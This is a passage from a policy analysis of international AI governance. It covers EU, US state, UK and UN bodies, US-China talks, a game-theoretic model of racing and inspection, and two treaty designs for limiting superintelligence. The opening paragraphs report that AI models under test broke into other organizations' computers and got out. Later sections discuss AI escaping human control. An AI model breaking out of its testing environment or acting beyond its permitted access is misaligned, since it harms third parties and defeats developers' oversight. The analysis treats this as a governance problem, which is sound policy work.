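The companies' best legal defense is that the break-ins happened during tests. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model's release, and several lawyers think this exemption covers the incidents. Unnamed people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could instead count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The companies could argue that this reading would make the exemption nearly meaningless.

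The Commission might also point out that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and that the models broke into other organizations' computers. This argument is rather weak, because the Act defines such testing as a planned trial outside a laboratory or simulation, and neither company planned for its models to get out. The Commission would have a better case if any of the models were already on the European market when the incidents happened, because the exemption ends at release.

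If the lawyers are right, the Commission, the strongest AI regulator outside China, has little authority over a model during the months when its developer is training and testing it. A company could also use a powerful unreleased model for its own research, and the Commission might have no say until that research produced something for sale. A treaty for an international agency should therefore explicitly cover training, testing and internal use.

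### American laws and government testers

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and release a report with each new frontier model. They must report most critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The law protects employees who report serious dangers. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, less than a thousandth of the €1.2 billion fine in the European example.

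New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It has similar disclosure rules, gives developers 72 hours to report incidents and creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator. The version legislators passed in June 2025 also barred developers from releasing a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that replaced this ban with rules closer to California's, which removed the state's clearest legal basis for keeping a dangerous model off the market.

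Illinois's SB 315 adds independent verification of developers' key disclosures, according to *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026). This fills one of the bigger gaps in California's law, which mostly relies on companies' own reports. Lehane calls the spread of similar state laws "reverse federalism", because the states are creating a national standard before Congress does. He argues that states should leave highly technical reviews to federal experts, who have access to classified information. This is reasonable, since few states could hire enough people to test whether a frontier model can help design a weapon, but the federal experts can't require developers to let them test one.

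Those experts work mainly at CAISI, which began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. In 2023, Biden ordered developers to report very large training runs and the results of their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. On June 2, 2026, he signed a new order that set up a voluntary pre-release review of what it calls "covered frontier models", according to PPC Land. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all praised the order, Fortune (2026) reported.

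In July, Lehane wrote that the government was already testing models, although it had not finished writing the standards and timelines for those tests. The federal framework he described covered cyber capabilities, where the government has extensive expertise and the danger is easy to demonstrate. CAISI can learn a lot from such tests, but it cannot order a developer to submit a model or delay a release.

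The British government set up the AI Security Institute in 2023. It tests frontier models before and after release through agreements with the companies, but no British law obliges a developer to give it access. The institute can publish critical findings and advise a company to fix a problem, and ministers could ask Parliament to give it more powers.

Voluntary access has some advantages. A company may show a friendly expert an embarrassing weakness that it would hide from a regulator who could fine it, and testing can start without waiting for a law. But the company can also narrow the access or end it after an unwelcome finding. The IAEA had the same problem with Iran and the Additional Protocol. Governments would be wise to keep the cooperative testing and add a legal right of access as a backup, as the EU has done.

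### The international bodies

The network of national AI institutes is the closest thing to the technical side of an international agency. It first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with ten members, including the EU. The members compare methods and have tested some models jointly, partly to find out why laboratories using the same test can get different results. An agency would need to know this before it could defend a finding that a developer or government disputed.

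The network has no treaty and no inspectors, so it has only the information its members obtain. If the British institute found a dangerous ability in a model, it could warn the others as far as its agreement with the developer allowed. Only a member with legal powers at home, such as the EU, could use them to act on the warning. China is not a member, so sharing the results of an American test with the whole network would not reassure Beijing.

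OpenAI hopes the institutes will come to recognize one another's evidence. A developer could then take one set of tests instead of ten, and smaller countries would get results they could not produce themselves. Mutual recognition works well when countries trust each other's testers. It would be much less useful between the United States and China, because each would suspect the other of being lenient with its own companies.

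The United Nations has a scientific panel and a forum for governments. In August 2025, the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members serve as individuals, not as government representatives. The panel's yearly summaries of existing research could keep up with AI better than long reports like the IPCC's would. The General Assembly asked the panel to be relevant to policy without prescribing any. It is therefore very close to the body Afina and Lewis recommended. However, it has no right to examine companies' unreleased models, so its knowledge of the newest ones will be limited to what their developers choose to share.

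The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings together governments, companies, researchers and other groups. The General Assembly planned the dialogue's first two meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The chairs write a non-binding summary of the discussion. Both the panel and the dialogue cover only non-military AI, which leaves out some of the systems that rival governments would most want to inspect.

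None of these three bodies can give a developer binding orders, or even require a government to regulate one. The UN Security Council could in principle impose binding obligations on states if it decided that an AI system threatened international peace. But the United States and China both have vetoes, so the Council could not act against either of the two leading AI powers without that country's consent.

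The table compares the powers that OpenAI's leaders named or implied in 2023 with those that exist now. The EU holds most of the compulsory powers, but can use them only in its own market.

| Power in the 2023 proposal | Who has it in December 2026 | Can they compel a developer? | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect systems | European Commission; CAISI and the UK institute by agreement | The Commission can, for models offered in the EU | Clear authority over testing and internal use; any authority over military AI |
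| Require audits | Illinois, through SB 315; the Accord's six companies have promised them | Illinois can, for key disclosures | Common standards and a duty to publish the Accord audits |
| Test compliance with safety standards | European Commission; the planned Standards Authority might | The Commission can, under the AI Act | International standards that both the United States and China accept |
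| Restrict deployment | European Commission; Chinese authorities | Yes, in their own markets | A comparable power in US frontier AI law, and any worldwide power |
| Set levels of security | European Commission | Yes, for the most powerful models offered in the EU | A worldwide minimum |
| Track compute and energy | European Commission receives notices above 10^25 FLOP | Developers must notify it but do their own counting | Independent measurement and a worldwide register of chips |
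| Enforce a yearly cap on capability growth | Nobody | No | An agreed unit, a limit and a body to enforce it |
| Cover every project above a threshold | Nobody | No | A treaty that includes every country with frontier developers |

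## Would the United States, China and other states join, and what would make them comply?

Neither the United States nor China has offered to let foreign inspectors examine its AI developers. By December 2026, the two governments had agreed to warn each other about serious AI incidents, and President Trump had told the United Nations that he would not accept global control of AI. Many other countries want an international body, but most have no frontier developers for it to inspect.

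### What Washington has said

Trump addressed the UN General Assembly on September 22, the day before Altman spoke to the Security Council. He said he "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic, Hugging Face execs to brief UNSC on AI dangers, capabilities*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. He said America was leading China "by a lot" and that he intended to keep it that way. He also said his government would monitor AI through the Department of Justice.

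In early November, Trump sounded more flexible, saying "I don't mind guardrails" provided they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, November 2026, *Trump says AI risks can be managed...*). On November 19, he told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (IANS, 2026, *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks*, using White House pool reports).

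Trump may not have said "robust" regulation. Anadolu Agency's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026) and the Russian newspaper Kommersant both report that he opposed "globalist" regulation in the same sentence. The difference matters at home because a president who opposes robust regulation would also resist a strong American law. Either objection rules out the agency Altman reportedly favors. But a president who objects to globalism might still accept a deal with one other government, and Trump has been making small deals with Xi Jinping.

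### What Beijing has said

China has founded an international AI organization. On July 16, 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The founders include Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos. Xi Jinping called it China's answer to "the call of the Global South". Its stated purpose is to promote cooperation and keep AI beneficial, safe and fair. Nothing in Xinhua's accounts suggests that WAICO could inspect a developer or delay a model.

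China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, set out a fuller position at the Security Council on September 23. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language report, he wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing AI, with more say for developing countries. He called for better regulation, emergency response and cooperation across borders, and said humans should always have the final decision over military AI. He also criticized exclusive "small circles" that force countries to take sides. That complaint fits American chip controls well, though he doesn't name them in the report.

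China is thus more supportive of international institutions than the United States is, but it has not said that it would open its data centers to one. Fu also encouraged open-source development, and several leading Chinese companies publish their models' weights. An agency that stopped developers from publishing the weights of their most dangerous models would conflict with that policy.

### What Trump and Xi have agreed

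The most concrete progress came during Xi's visit to Washington in late September. A few days earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the talks left out chip export controls. Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* that, after the summit, both governments announced a communication channel for incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the dialogue planned for November.

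Bessent later said he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Such exchanges would be useful groundwork for an agency. But in mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert. The channel also depends on governments being willing to report their own embarrassing incidents.

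When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, Xi called for coordination to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to the official Chinese account in Xiong (2026), *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*. Bessent said the next day that the two leaders had agreed that humans would always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI would not launch major military actions by itself (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). The Chinese account doesn't mention such an agreement.

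The United States and China have not settled on a name for the technology. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said in September both leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence". In the Chinese account from Shenzhen, Trump uses that term, but Xi still talks about artificial intelligence.

### Britain, the EU and countries without frontier laboratories

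Britain wants to turn the shared language about human control into an international agreement. Prime Minister Andy Burnham plans to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI, according to his office's announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026). The United States, China and the EU all belong to the G20, but it works by consensus and its declarations aren't binding, so the compact will probably be only as strong as its least willing member allows.

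The EU would give up less than most by joining an agency, because developers selling there already face compulsory rules. France's foreign minister chaired the Security Council's September meeting. A European diplomat told Reuters that the meeting was mainly meant to draw attention to the danger of AI escaping control in ways that threaten international security, and argued that this danger was squarely the Council's business.

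António Guterres wants every country to have a vote on how AI is governed. "It cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies," he said at the conference where Xi launched WAICO, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). That principle appeals to most countries, which will be affected by frontier AI but won't build it, and which want access to the technology and some influence over it. The Express Tribune's *AI meets geopolitics* (2026), a Pakistani commentary on OpenAI's May proposal, welcomed a body that included both the United States and China because it might keep the world from splitting into two camps. But it expected mistrust and weak enforcement to limit what such a body could do.

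Countries other than the United States and China matter to an agency even if they never train a frontier model. Some host large data centers that foreign companies rent, and any of them could host a hidden one. An agreement between the United States and China alone would still have to deal with the chips in these countries.

### A small model of the race

Suppose the United States and China each choose whether to restrain their AI developers or let them race. The table gives illustrative values of each outcome for both countries, with the American figure first.

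| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States restrains | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |
| United States races | 5, 1 | 2, 2 |

If China restrains its developers, the United States gets a payoff of 5 by racing and 4 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. The United States does better by racing whatever China does, and the same is true for China. So both race and get 2, although both would get 4 by holding back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to hold back doesn't solve it, because each side does better by breaking the promise.

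Inspections and penalties can change the answer. Say that inspectors catch a cheat with probability *p*, and that being caught costs the cheat *F*. Racing against a restrained rival then pays 5 − *pF* on average, while restraint still pays 4. Restraint is the better reply when

*4 > 5 − pF, or pF > 1*

The fewer cheats inspectors catch, the larger the penalty must be. It must be worth more than 2 if they catch half of all cheats, and more than 10, which is twice the value of winning the race, if they catch one in ten.

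False accusations further raise the penalty needed to deter cheating. If inspectors wrongly accuse an honest country with probability *q*, restraint is worth only 4 − *qF*, and the condition becomes (*p* − *q*)*F* > 1. With a 50% chance of catching a cheat and a 10% chance of accusing an honest country, the penalty must exceed 2.5 instead of 2. This is one reason to worry about false alarms from the monitoring devices now under development.

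The easiest penalty to impose is for the other side to start racing again. A state that expected 5 from cheating would then get 2, a loss of 3, so a detection rate above one in three would be enough to deter it. This works only if the rival finds out in time. If the cheating state has already built a lead worth 4, it loses only 1 when caught, and even certain detection would leave it no worse off than if it had complied.

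### When trust would be enough

Suppose instead that the payoff from racing alone is only 3. Restraint is then the best reply to restraint, because 4 is more than 3, so mutual restraint can hold without penalties. Racing is still the best reply to racing, so each side will hold back only if it thinks the other is likely enough to do the same. If the United States thinks China will hold back with probability *t*, its expected payoff is 4*t* + 1(1 − *t*) from restraint and 3*t* + 2(1 − *t*) from racing. Restraint is better when *t* is above one half. Inspectors would still be useful, though more for reassuring honest governments than for deterring cheating.

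Whether a government values winning at 5 or 3 depends mostly on its view of AI risk. It will choose 5 if it expects to control whatever it builds and dominate its rivals with it, and less if it thinks a hurried winner might lose control. If winning is worth 5 when the AI stays under control and nothing when it doesn't, a 40% chance of losing control lowers the average value to 3. The average falls below 4, the value of mutual restraint, once that chance exceeds 20%. Evidence that AI is dangerous can therefore partly substitute for enforcement, at least if both governments believe it.

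The model doesn't address whether countries would join in the first place. Penalties apply only to members, and a country will join only if it expects to do better inside the agreement than outside. In the table, each side gets 2 if both race, so both should want to sign. But a government that expects to win the race may value continuing it at 4.5, and then no punishment for cheating would give it a reason to sign. Trump's claim to be leading "by a lot" suggests that his government may see the race this way. If China is behind, it has more to gain from a tie.

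### What could punish a cheat?

Countries could stop selling chips to a violator. This would hurt most states badly, since few companies make advanced chips, but it would hurt China less every year. Bessent said in November that China had ordered few of the H200s it was allowed to buy because it was trying to build its own supply. The penalty would also be hard to use against the United States, whose own companies design the chips. Taiwan and the Netherlands could in theory cut off manufacturing, but both rely on American protection.

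China has comparable leverage through rare earths, metals used in magnets and many electronic parts. Wu notes that China restricted exports of them in 2025 in response to American tariffs, and the White House was still trying to restore normal shipments in September 2026. So each country can already seriously harm the other's economy.

The United States and China also use tariffs and export bans in disputes unrelated to AI. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the two governments have been negotiating tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods, under a trade truce that lasts only until January 10, 2027. Tariffs and export bans deter cheating on an AI agreement only if a government can avoid them by complying. If they are imposed and lifted because of soybeans or Taiwan, a government has less to lose by cheating.

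The reward in Altman's July op-ed, conditional access to AI models, would give an agency little leverage over China, which builds its own. Market access is a stronger incentive for companies than for governments. A developer may change a product to keep its European customers, but a government that thinks superintelligence will decide the balance of power is unlikely to give it up to protect exports.

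An AI agency could not rely on the UN Security Council for sanctions any more than the IAEA can, because the United States and China can veto them. It would need penalties that take effect without the Council's approval. For instance, its members could agree in advance that a finding of cheating automatically suspends chip sales to the violator. They would still have to carry out the suspension, which would do them some harm too, and a country whose economy depends on the violator might find reasons to doubt the inspectors.

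### Do chip controls help or poison an agreement?

A US rule tightening chip controls took effect on November 19, the day Trump met China's president in Shenzhen. It requires licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (November 2026). Chinese companies had been renting advanced chips in data centers abroad, which let them train models on hardware they couldn't import.

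The controls seem to be effective. The Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026). The controls could help an agreement. China has more reason to accept parity with the United States if it is falling behind, and the United States could offer to ease the controls in return. Officials who enforce the controls also have to learn where chips are, which is much of what an inspector would need to know.

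But the controls also push China to make its own chips, in factories that no foreigners monitor. They give smugglers a reason to hide chips, which makes cheating on a future agreement harder to detect. And Chinese officials could reasonably conclude that American talk of AI safety is a pretext for keeping China behind. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts saw the new restrictions as a test of the thaw between the two countries.

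Whether the chip controls help depends on whether the United States would ever trade them away. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program in 2015 in return for sanctions relief. The chip rule offers China nothing comparable, since it doesn't loosen if a Chinese company tests its models or admits inspectors. Bessent treats the American lead as valuable in itself, and calls it the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers use in cyberattacks. As long as that is the policy, the controls strengthen America's position in a possible negotiation, but it has not agreed to hold one. Keeping the controls out of the September talks made the incident channel easier to agree on, but a serious agreement would have to cover them.

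### A treaty to stop superintelligence

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares have published the more drastic of two detailed designs. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the book's website, shows how governments might prevent that. The drafters say that they are not policymakers and that many of their numbers are guesses.

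Members would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. The example run on 100,000 H100 chips would exceed that limit in about seven hours. Developers would have to report runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP in advance and hand over the training code. A new International Superintelligence Agency could refuse or pause these runs. Smaller runs would need no approval.

Within 120 days, each country would move every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s into a declared site monitored by the agency. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The limit follows from the training cap, though it is very low compared with today's data centers. At 40% utilization, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so a small illegal cluster would not be much use. If inspectors couldn't tell what a site's chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

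The draft also covers research, because better algorithms would otherwise make the cap useless. Countries would ban work that makes frontier training more efficient, and the agency might monitor where former AI researchers work and live. A free society would give up a great deal of freedom by accepting these measures, and authoritarian governments could easily abuse them.

A council of 15 countries, including the five permanent members of the Security Council, would run the agency by majority vote with no vetoes. It could order an inspection of a suspicious site, which the host country would have to open within 24 hours. Countries outside the treaty generally could not buy AI chips. If someone still tried to build superintelligence, members could use sanctions, then sabotage, and as a last resort military force, even against a country that never signed.

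In the model's terms, Yudkowsky and Soares make *F* as large as possible. But a threat to bomb data centers in a country with nuclear weapons is hard to believe, and carrying it out could start the kind of catastrophe the treaty is meant to prevent. Force can also end the inspections it is supposed to support, as the bombing of Iran's nuclear sites did.

If governments shared the book's premise, they would need much less enforcement, because they would expect the winner of the race to die along with everybody else. The harsh penalties are for governments and companies that don't believe this, and these are also the least likely to sign.

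### Plan A

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published "Plan A", a story about the years up to 2040 in which the United States makes only good decisions and other countries behave as they realistically might. The writer Scott Alexander, who contributed to it, summarizes it in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026).

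The United States and China would first take joint control of the supply of new chips, then find existing chips and move them into data centers that each side could audit. Developers such as OpenAI and Alibaba could continue to train and sell models in those data centers, below a capability limit that both countries would raise together. In the mid-2030s they would stop at AI as capable as the best human minds and use it to work out how to make more powerful AI safe. Other countries would get access to the AI and a share of the wealth, but little real influence over decisions.

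Kokotajlo's group assumes that each side will cheat as much as it can. It estimates that the two governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips, and that a country secretly using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. So Plan A works mainly by reducing the gain from cheating, which is the 5 in the model, whereas the draft treaty increases the penalty.

The estimate is optimistic. If 1.5% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips stayed hidden, that would be about 300,000, three times as many as the example run needs. Algorithms are also improving, and if they cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year, then in under four years a cheat could use 1.5% of today's chips to do what now takes all of them. The decade of safety must therefore depend on slowing the spread of better algorithms. Alexander says that there are easy ways to slow it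 somewhat, but that stopping it entirely might take measures that look authoritarian.

He also acknowledges that such agreements tend not to last. The American and Russian limits on long-range nuclear weapons held for a few decades before they expired in 2026, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. He therefore wants the two countries to act quickly while an agreement holds. The plan's last step would be hard for China to accept. Around 2040, AI that researchers had judged trustworthy would get the power to refuse a nuclear launch, but Xi insists that AI must always stay under human control.

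| | Draft treaty | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Prevent superintelligence | Delay it until researchers can make it safe |
| Essential members | Major governments, with chips denied to outsiders | United States and China |
| Limit on AI | Fixed cap on training compute, plus a ban on some research | Ceiling on capability that rises over time |
| Who decides | Fifteen countries, by majority | United States and China, with others as observers |
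| Main answer to cheating | Sanctions, sabotage and, finally, force | Leaving a cheat too few hidden chips to win |

Governments seem more likely to accept Plan A because it needs only two countries at the start and lets their companies keep making money. It also avoids a global body, which fits Trump's position better than Guterres's. Altman's agency, as reported, is closer to Plan A than to the draft treaty, since frontier development would continue under inspection. But Plan A is much more specific about where the chips go and what the limits are for.

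### Is any of this realistic?

There are strong reasons to doubt that states would join. The American president has rejected global control of AI, and his treasury secretary sees the country's lead as its best protection. China has set up an organization with no reported power over developers. An American treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate, and although a president can make a deal without one, the next president can abandon it, as Trump abandoned the Iran deal in 2018. Even willing governments are slow to reach agreements. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated on and off for nine years before signing the first START treaty, which limited their long-range nuclear weapons, in 1991. An AI agreement that took as long would be signed at the end of 2035.

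The optimistic case is that leaders change their minds after a scare. The Cuban missile crisis ended in October 1962, and by the following August Washington and Moscow had set up a hotline and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests. There were some signs of a similar change in 2026. In September, ABC News reported that Trump was still calling fears of AI a "hoax". Within three weeks of the Security Council meeting, his government had agreed to an incident channel with China, and six AI companies had promised him to hire auditors. These concessions demanded little, but neither had looked likely a year earlier.

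The response to Chernobyl is perhaps the best guide to what governments would do after an AI scare. The reactor exploded in April 1986, and that September governments adopted a convention on warning each other about nuclear accidents. They did not adopt the Convention on Nuclear Safety until 1994, and it still has no international inspectors. The United States and China have already taken a step on AI equivalent to the 1986 convention. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) recommends that the two governments talk regularly before they need to. This is sensible, because officials who have never spoken will struggle to negotiate a harder agreement during an emergency.

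The kind of incident would matter as much as its size. If an American company lost control of its own model and the damage was mostly American, US officials might decide that winning the AI race is worth less than they thought, which would make restraint easier. If a Chinese model shut down an American power grid, they might decide that falling behind is intolerable. Unilateral restraint would then be less attractive, and public alarm that could have led to an agency would lead to funding for a faster race.
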